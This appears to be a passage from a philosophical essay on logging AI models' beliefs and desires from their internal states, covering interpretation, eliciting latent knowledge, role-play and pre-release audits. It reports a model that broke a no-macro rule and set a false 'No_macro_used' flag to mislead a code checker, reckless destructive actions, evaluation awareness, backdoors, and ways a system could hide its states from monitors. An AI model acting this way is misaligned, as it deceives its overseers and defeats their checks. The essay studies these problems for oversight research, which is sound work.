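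*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies this argument to thought logging. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation, a log will depend on the interpreter's prior choices as well as on the system. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or defend constraints strict enough that only one set satisfies them.

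The problem can look alarming. Suppose our agent assigns a value of 1 to deleting the folder if the backup is complete, −5 to deleting it if the backup is incomplete, and 0 to leaving it alone. Log A below describes this agent. Log B swaps "complete" and "incomplete" throughout, so it describes an agent that expects and wants the records to be lost.

| | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the backup is complete | 0.9 | 0.1 |
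| Value of deleting if it is complete | 1 | −5 |
| Value of deleting if it is incomplete | −5 | 1 |
| Expected value of deleting | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both logs predict that the agent will delete the folder. The same trick works for any set of choices. Let *π* rearrange the possible situations one to one, without changing what the agent does in them, and define new credences and utilities by *P′*(*w*) = *P*(*π*(*w*)) and *u′*(*w*) = *u*(*π*(*w*)). Then for every act *A*,

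$$\sum_{w\in A}P'(w\mid A)\,u'(w)=\sum_{w\in A}P(\pi(w)\mid A)\,u(\pi(w))=\sum_{w\in A}P(w\mid A)\,u(w)$$

The last step holds because *π* only changes the order of the terms. The two descriptions therefore imply the same choices, even after the agent learns something new, as long as log B rearranges the new credences too.

Lewis's principle of charity rules out log B. The agent has read a status page showing that every file was copied. Anyone with that evidence would conclude that the backup is complete, but in log B the agent concludes the opposite. The information condition also counts against log B, since the state labeled "the backup is incomplete" becomes stronger when backups succeed.

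A practical reason to accept charity here is that it selects the log people can use with their ordinary expectations about evidence. This partly meets the demand in the abstract. Someone who read "wants the records lost" in log B would expect the agent to welcome a report of a power failure, but the report would make the agent less willing to delete the folder. A reader could predict this from log B only by remembering that, in log B, evidence works backwards.

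Charity doesn't rule out every rival interpretation. Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that somebody means addition by "plus", rather than a function that agrees with addition on all the numbers the person has dealt with and gives 5 for the rest. For a language model, we can choose a function that differs from addition only on numbers too long for the model to process. The two interpretations then agree on every input the model can take. Lewis later added a constraint for such cases, that we should prefer contents built from natural properties, meaning those that mark real similarities between things. This favors addition, which is more natural than its rival.

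This seems right for addition, but an interpreter can judge what is natural only by human standards. The chess network that tracked a feature without a human name would be a hard case, because the feature might look to us like an arbitrary collection of positions and still be the simplest way to describe what the network does. Applied carelessly, the constraint would bias the log toward familiar concepts in the cases where they fit worst.

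Lewis's interpreter already knew every physical fact about Karl, so internal access adds no facts that Lewis had overlooked. Lewis declared that a proof that two perfect solutions were possible would only show that we had not found all the constraints, which is closer to a statement of faith than an argument. But looking inside is enough to settle many practical disputes. Researchers could search the coding agent for a state that distinguishes skipped tests from completed ones, then change that state and see whether the report changes. If the agent represents the tests as skipped while it writes "passed", it has not simply overlooked the fact that they were skipped.

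Even then, more than one interpretation can fit. Suppose every person has exactly one passport. We can reinterpret a model's state for Greg as standing for Greg's passport, and its state for living in Italy as standing for belonging to someone who lives in Italy. Every sentence keeps its truth value, and every prediction stays the same. Davidson compared such alternatives to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. A supervisor could use either log, as long as nobody combined entries from both.

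When two logs predict different actions, a supervisor has reason to worry about which is correct, but an experiment can in principle distinguish them. It is harder to choose when the constraints on interpretation conflict. For example, an agent with fragmented beliefs might look more rational on one interpretation and better informed on another, and both might predict its actions about equally well. It would be better for a log to record both interpretations than to choose one.

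### What a model knows and what a person would say

Even if the facts determine a single log, training may not find it. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video looks normal, but the system's internal model may represent the theft.

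The developers want a reporter, a component that uses the system's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases in which people know the answer. A reporter that passes on what the system knows will get all these cases right, but so will one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only when a theft has fooled the people, and those cases are either missing from the training data or mislabeled.

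Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into a theorem. They represent the agent's surroundings as a diagram of variables and causes, and they call an answer honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. An honest answer can therefore be false, as when a soccer referee trusts a usually reliable linesman who has made a mistake. An evaluator, either a person or another system, rewards the agent for matching the evaluator's own best guess. The paper calls an agent that aims to match that guess an "evaluation simulator".

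The main result is that if an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals. Let *D* be the agent's answer, *y*\* the most probable value given what the agent observes, and *E* the evaluator's guess:

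$$U=1 \text{ if } D=y^*,\qquad \tilde U=1 \text{ if } D=E$$

with 0 otherwise. In training, *E* always equals *y*\*, so the same behavior is best for both goals. An agent that pursues *Ũ* everywhere is therefore optimal throughout training, and an indifferent method has no reason to reject it. Outside training it repeats the evaluator's mistakes.

A second theorem covers evaluators that do make mistakes in training. If the agent can learn to predict the mistakes, every agent that performs optimally is dishonest. Friedl and colleagues use the example of an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

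| Test | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward, 1,000 labels, all right | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Training reward, 1,000 labels, 10 predictably wrong | 990 | 1,000 |
| True answers on 100 later programs with bugs the engineer misses | 100 | 0 |

In the first row training can't distinguish the agents, and in the second it favors the wrong one.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers to one of them. These assumptions make honesty easier than it would be in practice. If the agent's concepts had no human equivalents, it would be unclear what would count as an honest answer.

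The assumption of indifference is questionable because no real training method treats all successful networks alike. Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights, finds some solutions much more readily than others. The theorem shows that a dishonest agent is possible but gives no probability for it. If gradient descent tended to find honest reporters, the theorem would still be true but would matter much less. Nobody has shown that it does. Reporting the answer might be easiest to learn for a model that already represents it, but a model trained on human writing is also very good at predicting what people will say, and might learn to report that instead.

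Developers can also increase the number of cases they can check. They could inspect the vault directly in some training cases, or hide information from one evaluator and score answers with the help of another who has it. The second method penalizes an agent that imitates the less informed evaluator, but not one that imitates the better informed evaluator, who will also have blind spots.

The theorem covers only feedback that depends on the agent's behavior. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods could supply a different kind of feedback, and a thought log would be an obvious source. But a truth probe that learns from people's labels has the same weakness as the reporter. A log avoids this weakness only if it rests on further evidence, such as interventions showing which of two states the system relies on when it acts. The vault system should act on the diamond's real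 location, for instance by alerting the guards, even if its reports to developers match what the video suggests.

### Whose attitudes the log records

Lewis's format for an entry begins with a subject, Karl. Chalmers's sample chess log leaves the subject out, which seems harmless when one program is playing one game but matters more with a language model. Suppose a developer instructs a model to speak as Charles Darwin in 1882, and a user asks how sunlight reaches the Earth. The model replies that it travels as waves in the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists of Darwin's time believed in but later physicists abandoned. Someone then has to decide whether to log a belief in the aether.

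In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest two ways of describing such a system. The simpler is that it plays a single character. The other is that it holds many possible characters in superposition and narrows them down with each word it produces. They illustrate this second description with a guessing game in which a model claims to have thought of an object but may not have settled on one. If the user asks it to produce its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits the earlier clues. If the model hadn't settled on an object, a log entry that it "has chosen a pencil" would be wrong at the start of the game, even if its final answer was a pencil. A logger could check a particular model's activations to see whether it has settled on an object.

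The choice of subject changes the Darwin log as follows:

| Subject | Attitude | Content |
|---|---|---|
| The character | Belief | Light travels through the aether |
| The running instance | Belief | There is no aether |
| The running instance | Intention | I answer as Darwin would |
| The network | Disposition | To assert the aether when playing Darwin and deny it otherwise |

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, provide some evidence for the second row. They had models play ten historical figures and five general types from the past, and applied truth probes to false statements that the characters would have believed. In one method, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, this raised the score of the characters'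 false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that the characters would also have accepted scored 0.86.

A reading of 0.43 is not clearly "false", but most of it presumably reflects how plausible the statements sound, since they must have scored about 0.38 before the training. The models' behavior also suggests that they were not committed to the claims. When a user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the fine-tuned models defended the characters' false beliefs 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.9 percent for true statements the characters would have accepted. They often withdrew the claim while still speaking in character. A log of the character's beliefs would then have to record that Darwin changed his mind about the aether after one vague objection, while a log of the instance's beliefs would record no change.

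The two subjects become more alike under deeper training. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained models on a written description of a character's outlook and the character's reflections about itself. These models defended the false beliefs 62.3 percent of the time, and the probe reading rose by 0.124. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The probe reading for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The model also used false claims in later reasoning 82 percent of the time, so it would be a poor description to say that it was only playing a villain.

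A model's answers about itself don't settle the question, because the word "I" in them could refer to the character, the instance or both. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, while playing a human professional, described itself as both a large language model and an engineer. When researchers steered its activations away from its usual assistant character, it denied being a language model.

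Philosophers disagree about which entity has the beliefs, even when the AI system isn't playing a historical figure. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity that belongs to a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his reasons. A model, as an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process successive messages in different cities and use one chip for many conversations at once. This leaves the virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computation takes place. But a service can switch models during a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation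 from the last.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists in the required way, because only the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. Keeling and Street (2026) defend the reality of characters against him, arguing that the user and the model simulate a character's mind together. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connection is much richer than a transcript, because attention carries internal information forward from earlier positions. In Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers and 8 sets of stored vectors per layer, the prediction at the 101st token can draw on

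$$8\times 80\times 100=64{,}000$$

separate channels, each carrying 128 numbers. They consider the virtual instance one of the strongest candidates, along with two that give personas a larger role. On one of these, a persona that appears in many conversations with the same model is a single subject.

For thought logging, the virtual instance seems the best default. When a service switches models, the new model receives the text but not the old model's activations, so a logger has to start reading different internal states. But a safety monitor can't ignore the character. If a model with access to a company's files plays a villain who wants to delete them, acting on that goal destroys the files whichever subject has it. The simplest remedy is to restore Lewis's first column and allow several entries for the same moment.

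### The same computations in different surroundings

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its rivers and seas contain XYZ, a substance that looks and tastes like water. When a person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth both say "there is water in the ocean", the first is talking about H₂O and the second about XYZ, although nothing inside their heads explains the difference (ignoring the XYZ in the duplicate's body). If Putnam is right, what a thinker believes depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, so knowing all of a network's activations would not be enough to determine its log.

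The problem is easy to reproduce with software. Suppose a company runs two copies of an agent, one connected to a real server in Frankfurt and the other to a simulation of it. Both receive the same inputs, so their activations are identical, and both represent that the server is full. The first copy has a true belief about the real server. The second has never had contact with that server, so its belief seems to be about the simulation, or about nothing.

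Chalmers offers three replies. The interpreter can receive facts about the environment as well as computational facts, although it may be unclear which environmental facts to include, and some may be unknown. Alternatively, the log can record narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal states. As a compromise, the interpreter can use environmental facts where they are available and otherwise replace a word such as "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

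The entry "the server that I control is full" would be correct for both copies of the agent and would predict what both do next. Someone deciding how urgently to intervene also needs to know which copy controls the real server, but the company's own records show that. If one copy began to suspect that it was in a simulation, its internal states would have to differ from the other's, and a log of narrow content could record the change.

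Descriptions give the interpreter back some of the earlier freedom, though. A language model associates water with thousands of descriptions, including "the liquid in the oceans" and "the substance with the formula H₂O". On Twin Earth the first would fit XYZ, while the second would fit nothing. The interpreter has to decide which descriptions belong to the content of the model's belief, and different choices give different logs. In most entries the choice won't matter, because all the descriptions fit the same thing.

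Most of a language model's contact with the world comes through text, which raises the question of what its words refer to. Steffen Koch uses a causal theory of names to argue that a name in a model's output refers to whatever it refers to in the language the model learned from. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, responds that this strategy is more controversial than it needs to be. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject Koch's conclusion. They argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, that models plausibly lack these intentions, and that deferring to human usage can't substitute for them.

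Their argument is about outputs, so it may not apply to a log based on internal states. It would still create difficulties for any method that takes a model's written reasoning at face value. Evidence that a model plans its rhymes doesn't refute the second premise either, because intending to produce the word "rabbit" isn't the same as intending to mean rabbits by it.

### Whether beliefs and desires are the right units

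The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland object to the whole vocabulary of belief and desire. They consider it part of folk psychology, a rough, inherited theory of the mind that science may discard, as chemists discarded phlogiston. Paul Churchland complained in 1981 that this theory had hardly improved since the ancient Greeks and offered nothing useful about sleep, learning or mental illness. If it describes humans poorly, there is even less reason to expect it to suit a network with a very different structure and history.

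William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made a more specific argument in 1990, using a small artificial neural network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output. They trained it to classify 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. Every weight helped to store every sentence, so no part of the network corresponded to the belief that dogs have fur. A second network, trained on the same sentences and one more, had different weights throughout. They argued that we ordinarily think of beliefs as separate things, so that we can ask which one made somebody act. If human memory works like their network, that question has no answer, and there are no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

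This would be especially damaging for reason logging. Suppose our agent believes that the backup is complete and that the folder contains only temporary files. Either belief would justify deleting the folder, and a reason log is supposed to show which one the agent acted on. Researchers can test whether the two beliefs are separate by changing one state while keeping the other fixed. The evidence from modern networks is mixed so far. The attribution graph for the faulty tool separated the influence of 491 from that of 492, but the edit meant to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome changed its answers only for some wordings. Some beliefs may be more separate than others, even within the same model.

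Chalmers doesn't think the project requires beliefs and desires to be basic parts of a system's design. People may be systems of the kind Ramsey, Stich and Garon describe, and we would still explain their actions by what they want and believe. He also allows that psychological laws that hold for humans, other than the belief-desire-action principle, may fail for AI.

Some readers object that the proposal throws away details that matter. Two networks might both believe *p* and so, arguably, "*p* or *q*". One might store *p* and work out "*p* or *q*" with a general logic circuit when asked, while the other stores "*p* or *q*" as a separate item. A plain log gives both the same entry. If both then learn that *p* is false, the first should stop accepting "*p* or *q*" unless it has another reason to believe *q*. The second may go on accepting it, because the separate item hasn't changed.

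One repair is to log only the attitudes that a system can activate within a fixed amount of computation. The critics doubt that this helps, because once the log has to mention how much computation is needed, describing the circuits directly might be simpler.

Reason logging seems a better answer. In the first network, the entry for "*p* or *q*" would link back to *p*, and in the second it would have no link. A reader could use the links to see which network is likely to drop the belief. The objection therefore holds for a plain list of attitudes but not for the extended log. It does show how much the log depends on its extensions, and the prediction study with Gemma found that current tools almost never supply such links.

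Chalmers replies more generally that one event can have several good explanations, and that a single explanation in terms of attitudes can cover cases that need separate algorithmic explanations. For example, two chess programs with no code in common may both give up a bishop because they expect to win the queen. Someone who knows this can guess what each would do if the queen were protected, without studying either program.

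His willingness to revise the categories also helps. The results on role-play suggest starting by distinguishing between asserting a claim in character, defending it when challenged and relying on it in later reasoning, since the same model did not always do all three. A log could record these separately and leave open which of them counts as a belief.

If every failure of the familiar categories is only a reason to refine them, it is hard to see what could count against the approach. The belief-desire-action principle offers a test. Researchers could check whether the goals and beliefs in a log, under whatever names they have settled on, together predict a system's actions in new situations better than a list of its past actions does. If the goals and beliefs repeatedly failed this test for some kind of system, even with better readouts, the Churchlands would be right about that kind of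 system.

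## What a log could be used for, and whether keeping one is ethical

Anthropic already produces fragments of a thought log when it audits its models before release, though no company seems to keep one in Chalmers's full sense. Anthropic has used these fragments to trace odd behavior to its cause and to look for reasoning that a model leaves out of its text.

### Audits before release

The readouts that led Anthropic to faulty training data came from five transcripts examined by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In each, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 switched from English to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The readouts mentioned the right language well before the model wrote any of it, and hardly ever mentioned another foreign language, so they were unlikely to be random inventions. Errors in the readouts matter less in this kind of work because researchers can inspect the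 faulty examples directly. A wrong guess would only have led to a fruitless search of the training data.

Readouts also helped the researchers trace a strange error in Opus 4.6 to its training data. The model sometimes worked out that the answer to a math problem was 24 and then repeatedly wrote 48. The researchers suspected that it had memorized problems with wrong answers.

A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, depends much more on the readouts being right. The model had to complete a task without macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway, and added a line to its script that set the variable "No_macro_used" to true. The blog post *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* reports that nothing in the script used this variable, and quotes a readout that described the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The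 model's written reasoning didn't mention a grader or a trick.

The false label is suspicious by itself, and the readout suggests a purpose for it. Together they would justify a tentative entry such as "wants the grader to conclude that there is no macro". But the model might instead have learned to add such labels to similar scripts without considering who would read them. Researchers could test this by varying whether the model expects the script to be checked. If the label was meant to mislead a grader, the model should add it less often when it expects no check.

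*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, reports that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic described came from earlier internal versions of the model. Anthropic considered the final version greatly improved, but not entirely free of reckless and deceptive behavior.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A log entry recording that awareness would rule out the excuse that the model didn't recognize what it was doing. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also has a section on the model's internal states, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in the review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

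### What a clean audit supports

An audit that finds a hidden goal can be very informative, but one that finds nothing may tell us little. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal. Suppose also that the audit would find such a goal 13 percent of the time, about the rate in the experiment with the planted goal, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal is still

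$$\frac{0.05\times0.87}{0.05\times0.87+0.95}\approx0.044$$

If an audit that detects such goals 75 percent of the time found none, the chance would fall to about 1.3 percent. How much a clean result lowers the chance therefore depends on the detection rate, which researchers can measure only for goals they plant.

Figures for Mythos Preview suggest that readouts can miss states that the model mentions openly. *Evaluation Awareness*, part of an online guide to its system card, gives the results for each turn of the model's behavioral tests:

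| Sign that the model recognized a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The readouts of the model's activations picked up a good deal that its text left out. But the model wrote about being tested in 1.1 percent of turns, and the readouts clearly agreed in only about a quarter of those. A monitor that read only the activations would therefore miss information in the text.

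METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined the broader argument that such audits are meant to support. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

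The review limits what a company can conclude from a set of audits that includes readouts, but it did not assess readouts separately, so it is not a verdict on thought logging. If a model is thought safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, that reason becomes weaker with each more capable model, even if the readouts look as reassuring as before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In its September system card, Anthropic explained that it now considered the risk of catastrophic harm low instead of very low because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The explanation mentions what models did in those evaluations, not anything researchers had read in their activations.

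METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff would now get nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and it has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Such access would matter a great deal for a thought log, because an outsider who sees only the entries a company has chosen can check whether they support its conclusion, but not what it left out.

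Chalmers concedes that a log would not guarantee safety, even with full access. A capable system that knew which of its states people were reading might keep important information out of them. Training a model against its own readouts could have the same effect unintentionally, as with written reasoning. A state might also be unreadable by accident. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a backdoor, a behavior that only a particular trigger sets off, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other techniques can detect it.

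### Who would read it

A complete set of natural language readouts for one layer of a 10,000-token transcript would total roughly 3.75 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read it all, though an agent can produce such a transcript in minutes. People could therefore read only a tiny part of a full log, and software would have to choose which part.

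During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to make a first selection of transcripts. According to *Section 4b* of the same online guide, an automated system periodically sampled transcripts and checked features for concepts such as deception, cheating on the training reward, evaluation awareness and distress. These features take much less compute to produce than sentences. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the guide, mentions a threshold at the 99th percentile for flagging transcripts.

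A percentile threshold keeps the amount of reading manageable but is a poor measure of how common a problem is. If a developer sets each feature's threshold at the top 1 percent of the transcripts it is checking, the system will flag about 1 percent of them for each feature, whether or not anything is wrong. If 3 percent of the transcripts involved deception, the deception feature would miss at least two-thirds of the deceptive ones. A fixed threshold would avoid this, but the developer would need to know what level of activity is worrying.

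Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that AI agents could search, cluster or summarize natural language readouts, and their auditing agents already read them while investigating the planted goal. A search works well for a known concern, such as finding every entry that mentions a grader. A summary can reveal an unexpected pattern, but the summarizing model may omit the one unusual entry that matters or present the readout's repeated mistake as a confident finding. Linking every sentence of a summary to the entries behind it would let a person check a few.

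The readers may also not be independent of the models they read. *White-Box Interpretability* describes the system that produced sentences from Mythos Preview's activations as an earlier version of the same model with further training, so it might share the flaws that auditors are looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that such a system may report honestly even when the model under study would not, because its training rewards it for describing the activation fully. This is plausible for states that greatly affect the reconstruction of the activation, but less so for a small difference in attitude, which hardly changes the reward.

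### What a log reveals about users

A log of an assistant's states also records information about the people who talk to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that readouts can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model can infer it from context. In the language-switching cases, the model inferred the user's native language, and the published Russian example came from a conversation about suicide and self-harm.

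Chalmers compares the effect of logging on users to that of monitoring their private conversations or journals. A log could reveal more than a journal, which contains only what its writer chose to put there, because it could also include the system's inferences about the user. If someone asks for help with a night-shift schedule and a sore back, the log could contain "the user is a nurse" or "the user may be pregnant", even if she mentioned neither. She has no way of knowing that these entries exist, and they may be false.

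The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which would plausibly include log entries about a user. It also gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, which would be awkward to apply to a log of a model's beliefs. If a model wrongly takes a French user to be Russian, the entry "the model believes that the user is Russian" is a correct record of a false belief. Changing "Russian" to "French" would make the log wrong about the model. The developer could instead mark the belief as false, or delete the entry once nobody needs it to explain what the model did.

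Deleting log entries, or never keeping a log, does little to protect users if the developer keeps the transcript. Anyone with the transcript and the model's weights can rerun the model on the same text and get much the same readouts. Keeping the log after deleting the transcript is also bad, because nobody can then check the log's inferences about the user against what the user wrote. The simplest rule would be to delete both at the same time. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that using Claude Fable 5 required accepting a 30-day data retention policy, which would give such a rule a natural deadline.

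Access rules could depend on the purpose of the reading. A probe for deception can return a number without revealing the user's occupation, so it could run on many conversations. A natural language autoencoder needs tighter restrictions because it may describe anything. This also makes it useful, since the researchers would not have found out why the model answered in Russian if they could ask only about deception. One compromise is to allow open-ended readouts on test conversations and on those of users who have agreed, and to require a specific reason for using them on any others. Anthropic compared evaluation awareness in tests and in ordinary chats, using chats from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training. People who agree to this may not expect researchers to read what the model inferred about them. Giving outside evaluators access helps them judge a company better,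 but it also lets more people see its users' data.

### A system's own claim to privacy

Chalmers says that logging a person's thoughts without consent would violate their privacy, and asks whether the same could be true of an AI system. Few people think that current systems have a right to privacy, since on the standard view they aren't conscious and don't matter morally for their own sake. But Chalmers thinks future systems may be conscious and fully reflective rational agents. Such systems would arguably have moral status and rights similar to ours, and we would then have to weigh violations of their privacy against benefits such as preventing harm to people.

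The argument that logging could invade a system's privacy depends largely on Chalmers's condition that the system be a reflective agent. Moral status alone would not be enough. A mouse can suffer, so it matters how we treat it, but recording its brain activity doesn't obviously invade its privacy. Privacy protects people's control over what others know about them, and their freedom to try out an ugly or foolish thought without being judged. A system would have an interest of this kind only if it could care about who knew its thoughts.

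Other philosophers have considered the broader conflict between AI safety and AI welfare. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argue in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025) that it is moderately strong. Developers constrain, deceive, watch and alter AI systems for the sake of safety, and doing these things to people would raise serious ethical questions. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad are more pessimistic. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, they argue that if we create systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. Long has also emphasized the common ground between the two goals, since protecting AI systems and controlling them both require understanding them.

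Thought logging belongs on both sides of this dispute because it is a form of surveillance and also a way to understand the system being watched. It seems less objectionable than some of the alternatives. Reading an activation need not change the system, whereas retraining does, and a reliable log might let developers run fewer tests that depend on deceiving a model about its situation. The objection is much stronger if developers punish a system for the thoughts they read. Punishing a system that considered blackmail and rejected it would take away the freedom of thought that privacy protects, and would also make the log less reliable as evidence.

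Getting a model's consent may not settle whether logging is ethical. A developer can train a model to agree to almost anything, so its agreement may show only what the training rewarded. To find out whether that agreement reflects a settled preference, researchers would probably need to examine the model's internal states, which is what they were asking permission to do. It is also unclear whose consent would count, because agreement given in one conversation need not apply to another conversation with the same model. And a system that was planning something harmful would have a good reason to refuse. Developers could still ask, and treat a refusal as a reason to explain the logging or narrow it, without letting the system veto safety checks.

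Reading a system's states could also benefit the system. If training had taught a model never to complain, a readout of its states might be the only sign that something was wrong. Anthropic's welfare assessment of Mythos Preview used emotion probes as well as interviews with the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as seeming increasingly frustrated in the case of the repeated 48. Correcting the training data would help users, and would also help the model if its frustration matters morally.

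The two aims can still conflict. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that steering Mythos Preview toward positive emotions made destructive actions more frequent, while steering it toward negative ones made them less frequent. Researchers had derived these emotion vectors from stories about characters, so the vectors may represent ideas of joy or fear without the model feeling either. If they did correspond to the model's welfare, a developer who increased the positive states for the model's benefit would also make it more dangerous.
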